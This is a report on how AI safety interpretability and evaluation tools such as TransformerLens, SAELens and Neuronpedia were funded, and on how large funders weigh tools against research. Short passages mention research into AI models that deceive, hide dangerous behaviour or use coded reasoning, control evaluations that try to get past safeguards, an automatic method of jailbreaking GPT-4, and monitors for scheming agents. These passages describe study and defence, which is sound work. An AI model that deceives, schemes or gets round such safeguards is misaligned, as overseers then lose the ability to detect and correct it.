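In its simplest form, an autoencoder takes the activations x and calculates the features as f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations as x̂ = W₂f + b₂. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make this total as small as possible:

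‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty for using many features at once, and λ sets its weight. Because the penalty limits the autoencoder to a few features for each word, each feature tends to stand for one recognisable thing. Joseph Bloom, who created SAELens, gave as examples words beginning with "M" and phrases associated with northern England or Scotland.

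Rebuilding a model's activations loses some information, and Bloom found that the model performed worse when he replaced the original activations with the rebuilt ones. He also doubted whether a method that favours short lists of features would always find the concepts the model uses.

Neuronpedia is a website for browsing the results. Bloom's first set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small produced about 295,000 features, far too many for one person to study. Each feature has its own page, which shows the text that activates it most strongly, the words it makes the model more likely to produce, and usually an explanation written by another AI model. Visitors can also type their own text to see whether it activates the feature. According to Neuronpedia, this is crucial because the strongest examples can be misleading.

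### Who kept TransformerLens running

After Nanda stopped maintaining TransformerLens, Bloom was for a time one of its two maintainers. The Long-Term Future Fund had given him $50,000 in February 2023 for six months of research into decision transformers, models that learn to choose actions much as language models learn to choose words. According to Bergal and colleagues, the grant's evaluator liked Bloom's early findings and thought that few people were studying the internals of such models. TransformerLens does not appear in any grant listed in their report, which runs to April 2023, but the list is incomplete because 52 recipients asked the fund not to report their grants publicly.

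In March 2024 Bloom asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with nearly 15 years' experience, to become the main maintainer. Meyer wrote in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he began part-time in April and found proposed changes that had been waiting a long time. Within a month, he and other contributors had dealt with all of them and added about 30 to the library. Volunteers had already written this code, but users could not use it in the library until somebody had time to review it.

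Meyer hoped to work on TransformerLens full-time for at least a year. His announcement does not name a funder. Users had told him that one of their most common problems was that the library did not support the model they wanted to study, and he expected this to get much worse as companies released more models.

The cause was the library's design, which required every model architecture (the basic plan that a family of models shares) to fit into a single version that TransformerLens's developers had written. This let researchers use the same code to study every supported model. But adding an architecture took a lot of work, and any difference from the original could introduce errors into an experiment.

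By mid-2025 Meyer had an early version of a replacement called TransformerBridge. It runs the original model code from Hugging Face and uses a small adapter to label the model's parts, so researchers can find the same kinds of activations in the same places. Developers have to write one adapter for each architecture, but they no longer need to rebuild the model.

On Manifund, Meyer asked for $13,000 to develop this for two months, with $10,000 for himself and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. His full goal was $30,000, enough for him to manage the library until the end of 2025. Among the regrantors, Nanda gave $13,000, Ryan Kidd gave $3,000 and Austin Chen gave $2,000. The total of about $18,000 covered the two months and left $5,000 towards the rest of the year.

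The engineering was also cheap. Meyer's share came to $5,000 a month, half of what Hobbhahn was paying Duong to work on Inspect that summer. But the request does not list Meyer's hours, so his hourly pay may not have been lower.

Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, said that open-source tools speed up the work of people outside large organisations, that TransformerLens was popular, and that he had often heard complaints about the problem Meyer wanted to fix. He also disclosed that he had created TransformerLens and that some of his projects would benefit, though he would not gain financially.

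Callum McDougall, who used TransformerLens, supported the request. He called the library "invaluable" to creating ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers, and described keeping such libraries running as "a neglected and difficult task". Another user, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, pointed out that more than 500 public code projects depended on it, including some from Meta, Apollo Research and METR. This is good evidence that people used the library, but neither Nanda nor McDougall compared the grant with a study the same money could have funded.

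In a later update, Meyer reported that the team had released a test version and had funding for full-time development until the end of the year. He did not name the funder.

### What happened when Meyer stepped back

Meyer had to step back before the new version was finished. Jonah Larson, a software engineer who had worked with him on other projects, became the main maintainer in February 2026. Meyer had introduced Larson to TransformerLens, and Larson had been contributing since the previous autumn. Larson released version 3.0 on 17 April, more than a year after work on the new design began.

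The project survived because Meyer knew a capable engineer who was willing to take over. Bloom had found Meyer in a similarly informal way two years earlier. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) does not explain why Meyer stepped back or who, if anyone, was paying for the work by then. The full-time funding Meyer reported had probably ended shortly before the handover, but there is no evidence that he left because of it.

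The new version supports 48 architectures, compared with about two dozen model families when Meyer released version 2.0. It also created more maintenance work. Larson planned to fix bugs as users found them, review the remaining proposed changes and restore the ability to spread one model across several GPUs. He expected to support the old system throughout version 3 so that existing experiments would still work. He acknowledged that the code that translates old names into new ones had "a real maintenance cost".

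Developers will also have to write adapters for new architectures. Larson was building a tool that would use Anthropic's Claude to draft them, which could make the library cheaper to maintain if the drafts are reliable. Someone would still have to check that each adapter gives the same results as the original model.

### A research grant that produced a tool

SAELens began as part of a research project. In July 2023 the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch gave Bloom $25,000 to continue his work on decision transformers. A second donation of $25,000 and several small ones brought the total to $51,400.

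After about four months, Bloom reported that progress had been slower than he expected and that other researchers' advances might have made some of his work redundant. He no longer thought his original question was the best use of his time, and he asked his two main funders whether he could switch to sparse autoencoders in language models. They agreed, and he built his own library for training the autoencoders, which became SAELens.

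Nanda, who was supervising Bloom in a research training programme called MATS, also supported the change. Bloom estimated that training one autoencoder on GPT-2 small could take 12 hours at $3 an hour, so a set of 12 would cost $432, before further experiments or work on larger models. He thought he might need two to five times his earlier computing budget of $10,000 a year.

### How Neuronpedia found its funders

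Neuronpedia started in 2023 as a game. Players tried to explain what individual neurons in GPT-2 small responded to, and a program scored their answers. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built a working version before he asked for money.

Chen gave Lin $2,500 from his regranting budget in July 2023 as a reward for work already done. His comments appear on the project's Manifund funding page, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. He estimated that the work would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates. He considered himself a good judge of web applications and thought this one was very well made. He was much less sure that it would help technical AI safety, and asked regrantors who worked in that field for their opinions.

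Lin also won $25,000 from another funder. Later in 2023, he wrote on a forum that a three-month grant was about to end and that he had been using his own money for servers and other bills, according to Neuronpedia. By 9 February 2024, the project's funding had run out and Lin was supporting it himself while working more than 70 hours a week.

He asked for $250,000 to run Neuronpedia for a year. Chen's $2,500 would have covered less than four days of that budget, which included $90,000 for taxes, $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases, $3,000 a month for contractors and other help, and $5,000 to $7,000 a month for his living costs.

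The Long-Term Future Fund then provided a year's funding, which allowed Lin to work full-time. By this point, Bloom had persuaded him to drop the game and build a service for researchers who used sparse autoencoders. Lin also applied to OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, a programme for AI safety research, which Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* lists among Neuronpedia's later donors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also contributed. Neuronpedia now names Coefficient Giving and Anthropic among its supporters, but does not say how much they gave or why.

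Chen's grant was early, but it did not keep Neuronpedia going for long. It may have helped Lin attract other funders, though he might have found them without it because he already had a working product.

The change of direction also complicates the case for long grants. If Chen had funded the game for three years, Lin might have felt obliged to continue it. Even after the change, Neuronpedia expected some of its features to be useful only briefly and recognised that researchers might find sparse autoencoders less helpful than they hoped. It described itself as an experiment in speeding up research, not as an AI safety organisation. A funder could sensibly have promised Lin longer support without specifying what he would build.

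After researchers had come to rely on Neuronpedia, Lin paused most major changes for about two months in early 2025 to reorganise and document the code so that other people could run their own copies. Lin explained in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025) that the team had been a bottleneck because it had to build new functions for each research group. By then the site held more than 60 million features and other concepts from 11 models, along with more than 50 million explanations.

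Anthropic's use of Neuronpedia was one sign of its value to others. In May 2025, Anthropic released software for tracing the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Users could explore the results on a website that Neuronpedia hosted, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

### Feature pages for Google DeepMind's models

In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Decode Research, which Lin and Bloom had formed to run Neuronpedia and SAELens, planned to create 40 million pages and automatic explanations so that people could browse the autoencoders' features.

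The Decode team asked for a grant on Manifund to pay for this computing. It had already made about 20% of the pages, and all the new money would go towards computing time or automatic explanations. The proposal refers to an amount agreed beforehand but does not state it. A single payment suited this task well because, unlike routine maintenance, it had a clear end.

Nanda had suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. He leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind that made Gemma Scope, so the grant would also make his colleagues' work easier to use.

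Chen supported the grant because he trusted Lin and Bloom, although he found the proposal "a bit sparse". He asked them to publish the data and link to it when they finished. Lin said he had left out details in case Google DeepMind wanted them kept private, but added more after realising the project was already public.

In August 2025 Nanda gave about $7,000 for SAELens and Decode's other projects, this time inviting David Chanin, a researcher whose work on sparse autoencoders he admired. Curt Tigges, the main team member with a research background, had decided to leave, and Nanda wrote on Manifund that Chanin's research experience would complement Lin's engineering skills. Bloom eventually joined AISI, where he leads work on making models' internal reasoning more transparent.

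| Date | Recipient | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Bloom | Long-Term Future Fund | $50,000 | Six months of research on decision transformers |
| July 2023 | Lin | One Manifund regrantor | $2,500 | Reward for building the first version of Neuronpedia |
| From July 2023 | Bloom | Donors through Manifund | $51,400 | Research that later produced SAELens |
| 2024 | Neuronpedia | Long-Term Future Fund | Not given by Neuronpedia | One year of work |
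| 2024 | Decode Research | Manifund donors | Not stated in the proposal | Computing for Gemma Scope pages |
| July–August 2025 | TransformerLens | Three Manifund regrantors | About $18,000 | Two months of development, with the rest for continued support |
| August 2025 | Decode Research | One Manifund regrantor | About $7,000 | SAELens and related projects |

### The case for quick grants from experts

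For each of his three invitations, Nanda knew what a tool needed, asked a suitable person to apply and supported a small, specific request. Other users could comment publicly on Manifund, so a regrantor could quickly find out whether they agreed.

In its case for regranting, Manifund argues that every professional grantmaker has a limited network and knows only some subjects well, so giving budgets to more people should uncover projects that a foundation would miss. It also thinks that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k", because each person will fund their best ideas first, while a foundation with a large budget eventually has to fund weaker ones.

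The TransformerLens grant fits this argument well, because Nanda knew both the code and its users' complaints. Chen's support for Neuronpedia fits less well, because he understood websites but not interpretability, and Lin soon abandoned the game Chen had admired. Chen did judge Lin's ability correctly, which agrees with Manifund's 2025 advice to "fund people, not projects".

Manifund listed its early support for Neuronpedia and Bloom among its best grants while raising money for its next round of regranting. A list of best grants shows what a good grant can achieve but not how often regrantors make one.

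### What short grants leave out

A small grant can run out before a longer one arrives. Lin kept Neuronpedia online at his own expense in early 2024, and Duong later worked on Inspect for five months without pay. A maintainer with less money saved might have had to stop, and researchers who relied on the tool would have lost time.

The grants were small partly because the applicants asked for small amounts. Nanda gave the $13,000 that Meyer had requested for two months. He could afford more, since he gave $60,000 to a fellowship for writers about AI in June 2025, which equals a year of Meyer's pay at the rate in the bridge request. Nanda did not explain why he gave no more, but he may have expected a larger funder to take over, as he did with Inspect Evals.

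Short grants also make it harder to train a second maintainer before the first one leaves. The TransformerLens request included $3,000 for Meyer's mentee, a sensible start, but Larson finished version 3.0. He already knew Meyer and had followed the project for months. If he had been busy, no grant described in the request would have paid for someone else to learn the system.

The funding also depended heavily on Nanda, who provided nearly three-quarters of the TransformerLens bridge money and all of the August 2025 regrant for SAELens, and who initiated the Gemma Scope request. If he had changed jobs or lost interest in interpretability, the projects would have lost a funder and an adviser who understood their work.

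Nanda's connections create conflicts of interest too. He wrote TransformerLens, supervised Bloom and worked with the team behind Gemma Scope. Disclosing a connection helps other donors judge a recommendation, but they still don't know which projects the regrantor never considered. A maintainer in another part of AI safety may be just as useful but not know anyone who can make grants. An open application process is one way to reach them.

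### How the Long-Term Future Fund judged tools

The Long-Term Future Fund offered such a process, and its median reply time in 2022 and early 2023 was 29 days. Although the fund focused on research, it also paid for maintenance. In spring 2023 it gave $60,000 for a year of building and maintaining resources for communities interested in AI safety and related subjects. A $15,000 grant covered a part-time trial and developer costs for an AI governance document-sharing hub. The fund also gave $3,000 to keep a copy of an AI alignment dataset in an Arctic archive for five years.

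The fund's managers found some of this work hard to judge. They put the $99,330 grant for websites and other digital infrastructure to a vote because the main evaluator strongly supported it but two colleagues had doubts. The fund usually leaned towards making a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*).

Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, was not especially impressed by any single website in the bundle, but he supported the grant partly because many people had told him the team had helped them. He believed that good infrastructure work often consists of small acts of support that are hard to see from outside. That belief helps explain why a tool can struggle when funders look for outstanding individual results, but relying on it also makes poor work harder to identify.

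An applicant whose project had not changed could get a different answer from the fund a few months later, because the fund's standard depended partly on how much money it had. Managers raised the standard as money became scarce, up to a peak around September 2023, then lowered it after more donations arrived. In 2023 they put on hold about 40% of the grants that met their standard, starting with the weakest.

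In 2024 the fund also became moderately stricter about interpretability grants. Zhang and colleagues said the field had attracted more money and jobs elsewhere, partly because of advances by researchers the fund had supported. Moving scarce money to neglected subjects makes sense, but more interest in interpretability also means more users for TransformerLens, SAELens and Neuronpedia, and the new money does not necessarily pay anyone to support them.

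### Why the fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure in August 2026. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that its managers had decided to step back. They believed donors had trusted them personally, so they thought it better to close the fund than to pass its name to a new team.

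The announcement gives several reasons for leaving. Many more funders now support AI safety, and the managers had other work they thought would do more good. The fund's head also argued that full-time grantmakers can lose touch with the work they judge, which is close to Manifund's case for regranting. Another reason was legal and administrative difficulty, as the fund belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity for which grants to individuals and companies could take a disproportionate amount of work.

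About $2.8 million of the remaining money was for existing applicants and other projects within the fund's scope. The managers planned to distribute much of this through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that Habryka had founded. Evaluators on the platform rank projects, and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. If several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Individuals could apply to the first round, which was expected to award between $15 million and $25 million.

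Maintainers could depend less on a single regrantor because one application reaches several funders, but conflicts of interest would remain. Lightcone waived its fees on the Long-Term Future Fund's money, but a reader of the announcement replied that the greater risk was bias in who received grants. In a small field, many applicants would be friends or former colleagues of the people distributing the money.

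### Will the new fund support tools?

The other $900,000 or so went towards starting the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team. EA Funds lists technical AI safety, AI governance, training people for the field and forecasting among the subjects the new fund will support. The launch announcement does not mention software tools or maintenance, but an interpretability library could qualify as technical AI safety.

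The new fund's grants would suit a small tool. The fund expects to give less than $150,000 in most cases and rarely more than $300,000. A year of Meyer's work at the 2025 rate would fit easily within that range. Lin's 2024 budget of $250,000 would be unusually large but still possible.

The fund's preference for new projects is a bigger obstacle. TransformerBridge might have counted as new because it replaced the way the library loaded models, but a year of Larson's bug fixes probably would not. The fund also expects most grants to produce little and a few to succeed spectacularly, whereas maintenance offers a fairly dependable benefit to people who already use the tool.

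Anyone can apply at any time, which could help maintainers who do not know a regrantor. EA Funds has also promised quarterly reports on what it supports and why, with the first due before the end of 2026.

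## How did large philanthropic programmes divide money between tools and findings?

Coefficient Giving, which works on a much larger scale than the Transformative AI Fund, committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). That is about ten times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in its whole existence. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. These totals do not separate tools from findings, so the wording of its calls and grants is better evidence of what it funded.

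### The $40 million call for research

In early 2025 Coefficient Giving opened a public call for applications on technical AI safety topics it had chosen. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) gave an expected budget of about $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. That budget equals about 11% of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025, so most of its money reached people by other routes.

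Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. If the staff liked it, they asked for a full proposal and aimed to decide within about two months. They offered five kinds of grant:

- research expenses, such as access to companies' models, cloud computing and data produced by people
- single projects, usually lasting six months to two years
- start-up money for new university laboratories
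- general support for existing research organisations outside universities
- money to start a new research organisation or team

This list had no separate category for shared infrastructure. Research expenses covered things that a team uses up in its own experiments, whereas a hosted service such as NDIF buys computing for other teams' experiments. General support was the most promising route for a maintainer, because a research nonprofit could use it to pay engineers. But the applicant had to be a research organisation or be joining one.

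Most grants were to be between $50,000 and $5 million. Meyer's $13,000 request for TransformerLens would have been unusually small, though funding for a full year of his work would have fallen within that range. Coefficient Giving also limited overheads to 10% of a project's direct costs. A laboratory with $500,000 of direct costs could therefore add only $50,000 for all shared university resources, which can include computers and the staff who run them.

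### Where applicants could propose something reusable

The call covered 21 research areas in five groups, and Coefficient Giving's guide to them, *TAIS RFP* (2025), gives example projects and conditions for each area. By a fairly generous count, seven of the 21 include requests for something that other researchers could reuse.

| Group | Areas | Reusable products invited | What else the group asks for |
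|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | Harder sets of harmful tasks and new evaluations | Attacks, defences and trials of safety methods |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | Tests of whether models can hide dangerous behaviour or understand their own situation | Experiments on deception, coded reasoning and mistaken human ratings |
| Model transparency | 7 | Interpretability benchmarks, datasets for monitoring, and small networks that researchers fully understand | New methods and explanations of how models work |
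| Trust from first principles | 2 | None | Estimates of rare failures, and theory |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | None | Written arguments and new research agendas |

The count excludes control evaluations, in which one team designs safeguards around an AI system and another tries to get past them. Applicants had to run these evaluations themselves, but the conditions did not require them to package the evaluations for others to use.

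Interpretability benchmarks are the only area whose whole purpose is to produce something reusable. Interpretability researchers have often disagreed about whether a method has explained a model. One suggested benchmark would settle this by using networks that carry out an algorithm known in advance, so that the benchmark's makers can check whether a researcher's method recovers the right one. Coefficient Giving wanted these networks to resemble real models as closely as possible, since a method that works on an artificial puzzle may fail on a language model.

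Coefficient Giving marked eight areas as favourites and three as areas where it would be hard to persuade. Interpretability benchmarks were in neither group.

In other areas, a reusable product is one suggestion among several. For jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules, applicants could write more realistic versions of the tasks in AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents. The staff had heard that models are easier to jailbreak when a task is obviously artificial, for example when it names somebody "John Doe". They especially welcomed tasks written for Inspect. Other teams could use these without converting them, but the funding did not cover maintenance of Inspect itself.

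Activation monitoring uses a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect misbehaviour from a model's internal activations. A probe can do well on its training examples and then miss the same behaviour in a new setting. The guide therefore suggests collecting several datasets that show one kind of misbehaviour, such as lying, in different situations, so that researchers could train a probe on a few and test it on the rest. For projects that put interpretability to practical use, a reproducible benchmark was desirable when feasible but not required.

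The guide also relied on tools from earlier projects. Applicants with new ways to find features inside a model were to compare them with existing methods on SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, where suitable. Applicants designing more transparent models had to build one at least as capable as a small model from the Pythia family. Coefficient Giving used this shared infrastructure to set its standards, but did not offer money to maintain it in any of the 21 areas.

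### How a call can leave out maintenance by accident

Suppose the maintainer of TransformerLens had applied for a year's salary. The library would help people working on monitoring, finding features, toy models and practical uses of interpretability. But applicants in the monitoring area had to compare their method with strong alternatives, and applicants working on features had to name a weakness of sparse autoencoders that they would address. A year of fixing bugs would meet neither requirement. Coefficient Giving also warned that it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to the dangers that concerned it most, such as AI agents that develop goals of their own. The maintainer could make that connection only through other people's research.

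Comparing proposals one area at a time would add to the problem. For example, maintaining a library might add 3 units of value in each of five areas, while the best study in each area costs the same and adds 5. An evaluator who looks only at one area will always prefer the study, even if they consider maintenance important. Yet the library adds 15 units in total, three times as much as any one study. In general, a tool loses everywhere if it adds less value in each area than the best study there, however large its total value.

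The texts partly support this account. The conditions for each area describe studies, and Coefficient Giving said it would prioritise applications that fitted an area. Its staff admitted that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not meant to rank the most important research. In the area on features, they preferred substantially new techniques to small modifications of old ones.

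But the staff expected to fund some research outside the 21 areas, and no rule barred spending general support on maintenance. They did not explain in the call how they would compare applications from different areas, so they may have noticed when one tool served several areas. The call's wording shows how a maintainer's application could fail, but an actual refusal would be stronger evidence.

Another Coefficient Giving call from the same months is better evidence that the funder had no rule against infrastructure. *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant for harder benchmarks, research into evaluation, and "improving third-party model access and infrastructure". The last category was for ways to let outsiders carry out meaningful evaluations while keeping models secure. Bau had similarly suggested that a trusted host could let auditors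 study closed models.

The evaluation call probably included a category for infrastructure because poor access was one of the problems it was meant to solve. For the technical call, staff listed questions about how models behave and how to control them, and treated the tools for answering those questions as expenses. A team like the one behind Inspect Evals would have had a better chance with the evaluation call. The team's yearly cost of £360,000 was well within the range of grants, but it would still have had to argue that routine upkeep improved infrastructure for outside testers.

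### Buying benchmarks with research grants

Coefficient Giving had already used research grants to buy a reusable product, in an earlier call for benchmarks that measure how close AI agents are to doing consequential work in the real world. It argued that almost no existing benchmark was designed to measure the difficult, open-ended tasks that most professions involve. Universities, nonprofits and independent researchers could apply, as could projects inside companies if the grant was restricted to the project. The grants covered the cost of using models and other computing.

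A suitable benchmark needed a set of tasks, an environment in which the agent could act and a way to score the agent. Coefficient Giving wanted high scores to reflect real ability. It also wanted the hardest tasks to matter, which in practice meant that they would take a human expert at least several hours. The tasks had to vary enough in difficulty for scores to rise gradually, because scores that jump from near zero to near full marks give little warning of progress.

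Princeton University received $1,045,620 under this call for a project led by Karthik Narasimhan to build a benchmark of how well agents do software engineering. A critic objected in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* that at least two of the grants went to professors who were developing AI agents. Narasimhan described his goal as building intelligent agents that learn from experience.

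The objection has some force, because a good benchmark tells the public how capable agents have become but also gives developers a target. The Long-Term Future Fund had worried about EleutherAI for similar reasons. Coefficient Giving was aware of the problem. *Open Phil releases RFPs on LLM benchmarks and forecasting* mentions a post by Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, on whether its calls for proposals would speed up AI capabilities. But people who build agents are likely to know which tasks are realistic and where a test is easy to cheat, so choosing only researchers with no interest in building agents might have produced worse tests.

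Coefficient Giving ran a companion call for studies and forecasts of what AI systems would do in practice. It closed in May 2024 after awarding $2 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems*. The Princeton benchmark, which others could reuse, cost more than half as much as all these grants combined.

Benchmarks also suit one-off grants better than software does. In its 2025 guide, Coefficient Giving expected models to reach the top scores on many of the evaluations it listed, as they had on earlier ones. Maintenance cannot make a test hard again, so a funder may then do better to pay for a new one. Software libraries don't become obsolete in this way. However, even a short-lived benchmark needs some upkeep while people use it.

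Smaller funders have also paid for test collections directly. In January 2024 the regrantor Dan Hendrycks gave $190,000 to a PhD student and an undergraduate, who used it to pay consultants for 3,600 questions, at about $53 each, on hazardous knowledge in subjects such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Manifund describes the resulting test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, as the standard benchmark of hazardous knowledge for researchers trying to make models forget dangerous information. Robust forgetting was one of the 21 areas in the 2025 call, so applicants could seek money to study it using a test that another funder had already paid for.

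### Grants for the people who build tools

Coefficient Giving's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* lists three grants supporting Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University, which total about $1.77 million. One, recommended in September 2023, was $116,072 for Sam Marks to work there as a postdoctoral researcher on interpretability. The other two were for Bau's research on interpreting language models, one of $562,128 and a later one of $1,095,017, each over two years.

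All three descriptions are about research, and none mentions NDIF or NNsight, the tools that NSF paid for. The two funders funded different work at the same laboratory. When Coefficient Giving contributed to an NSF programme, it also chose one that paid for research projects, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

The division was less strict in practice, because Coefficient Giving also supported some of the people who built NDIF. A researcher paid to work on interpretability can also build software for that work and then share it.

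Coefficient Giving recommended a more mixed grant of $737,000 over two years to Atticus Geiger's Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group. The grant was for interpretability research, open-source course materials and a mentoring programme. Other teachers can reuse the course materials, but these are not infrastructure in the narrower sense of software, computers or data. The grant description does not divide the total among the three activities, and the only reason it gives is that the grant is part of Coefficient Giving's work on risks from advanced AI.

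That is also the only reason given for the $116,072 grant. The descriptions show what Coefficient Giving paid for but not whether it considered alternatives, such as funding an engineer's salary. The same is true of its larger grant for interpretability research at EleutherAI.

### Shared computers

Coefficient Giving has been more explicit about paying for equipment. It recommended $1,443,540 over three years for Hofvarpnir Studios to "create and maintain" a computing cluster, according to Longterm Wiki's *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research*. The main user was Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence also had access.

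In May 2025 it recommended another $2,587,634 over three years for Steinhardt's laboratory to buy computing resources. This was about $863,000 a year, up from about $481,000. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* lists his students and others affiliated with Berkeley as the users.

Both grants served a small group of known researchers. Their benefit is easier to judge than that of a public library such as TransformerLens, because the funder can ask what Steinhardt's laboratory plans to do with its computers. But researchers elsewhere gain only from what the group publishes.

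The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and helps people enter the field, built a computing cluster for a wider group. Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* describes 256 A100 GPUs, free for safety research, with a support team. NDIF listed 32 GPUs in June 2026, though of different types. Unlike NDIF, a general cluster gives each project its own computing, which researchers can also use to train or attack models.

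Users of the cluster produced both findings and tools. One group found an automatic way to get past the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Another found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. A third created a benchmark with 13 measures of ethical behaviour, including deception and power-seeking. Bau's laboratory also used the cluster for several papers.

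Coefficient Giving recommended $5,160,000 to the Center for AI Safety in November 2022 for general support (*Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*). The published reason for the grant briefly describes the centre's research and field-building but does not mention its computing cluster. The centre was free to spend some of the grant on computers, but the description does not show how much, if any, it spent that way.

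General support may therefore hide much infrastructure spending. It can also suit infrastructure well because managers can move money to repairs without asking the funder, though they can just as easily move money away from infrastructure.

### A $160 million grant for research

In July 2026, Resolution, a new nonprofit, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The grant is four times the planned budget of the 2025 call and almost 18 times NSF's award for NDIF.

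Researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus formed Resolution, which Geoffrey Irving leads. Manifund's regrantors had helped start Timaeus, a research group, with $143,000 in 2023. Resolution's staff want stronger reasons to believe that a highly capable AI system will be safe before anyone trains it. They plan to use mathematical theory and experiments, and to automate much of the work with AI systems. They think a proof can guide automated research better than a large number of experiments, because it is a more reliable sign that an idea is worth pursuing.

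Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Most of the money is for findings. Resolution intends to pay its researchers well above the usual nonprofit salaries and to buy GPUs for small and medium-sized experiments.

The base also includes what Resolution calls a small regranting budget, partly for good alignment research elsewhere and partly to "give back to shared community infrastructure that we depend on". The announcement does not give the budget's size. Even 1% of the base would be $1.08 million, 60 times what three regrantors gave to TransformerLens in 2025.

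This is an unusual way for a large funder to pay for tools. Coefficient Giving made a single decision about research and left the decisions about infrastructure to Resolution, which uses the tools. Like other regrantors, Resolution's staff will probably know best the tools they use themselves. Maintainers are not guaranteed a share of the budget, which is small and also has to cover outside research.

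Coefficient Giving said it made the grant because it wanted to "bet big from the start" when it had high confidence in a team. More generally, its staff believed that AI systems able to transform the world might arrive within a few years. They also expected a wave of new donors and thought organisations needed time to grow before the money came. Coefficient Giving did not compare these choices with spending on shared tools when it explained them.

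A funder who fears that time is running out could have reason to fund either tools or findings. If only a few years remain, the funder may prefer research aimed directly at the central problem, since a new tool takes time to build and spread. But maintaining a tool that hundreds of people already use helps them immediately.

Coefficient Giving has also expanded its support for public data. In 2026 it recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, more than double its support over the previous four years. Part of this was for a larger programme of benchmarks and data that other researchers can reuse. The money also covers new work on the economics of AI, but Coefficient Giving disclosed only the total. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for its studies of AI control, to expand its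 research.

| Recipient | Amount | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| Hofvarpnir Studios | $1.4 million | Creating and maintaining a computing cluster |
| UC Berkeley | $2.6 million | Computing for one laboratory and its associates |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | General support |
| Northeastern University, three grants | $1.8 million | Interpretability research |
| Geiger's group | $737,000 | Research, course materials and mentoring |
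| Epoch AI | $68 million | General expansion, including benchmarks and data |
| Redwood Research | More than $70 million | Expanding its research |
| Resolution | $160 million | Alignment research, with a small budget for regrants |

The growth in grant size creates a difficulty for small tools. Coefficient Giving named staff time as the main limit on its giving, and an employee who spends a week assessing a maintainer's request for $60,000 cannot spend that week on a grant a thousand times larger. Small requests took less time to assess after the funder shortened its investigations and began requiring approval from only one person besides the main investigator for most grants, but they still compete with large grants for the same employees' time.

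Founders of new tools may have a better chance of funding than maintainers of old ones. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in 2026, calls for people to create the "research, technologies, and institutions" that AI safety needs, and points to basic problems "that no one owns", which could include unmaintained libraries. The programme emphasises founders, but Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* also invites existing teams and people with ideas of their own.

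### The AI Safety Fund and Schmidt Sciences

The AI Safety Fund awarded its 11 grants through calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The grants totalled more than $5 million, or more than $454,000 each on average.

Of the 11 project titles that the Frontier Model Forum announced, four name benchmarks or evaluations. FutureHouse, for example, proposed benchmarks for AI that designs experiments, and SecureBio proposed tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Other projects might produce reusable software, including Apollo Research's monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users and Faculty AI's automated tests for biosecurity risks. Morgan State University's comparison of people doing security work with and without AI looks more clearly like a study. The titles show only what applicants planned to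 make. None is about maintaining an existing tool.

The Meridian Institute, which is separate from Meridian Labs, ran the fund until announcing in June 2025 that it would wind down. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, then took over and decided to spend what was left of the original $10 million or so on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent obstacles. A broken library can be an urgent obstacle for many teams, but a maintainer would struggle to present the upkeep as narrow, because it is open-ended and benefits many projects at once.

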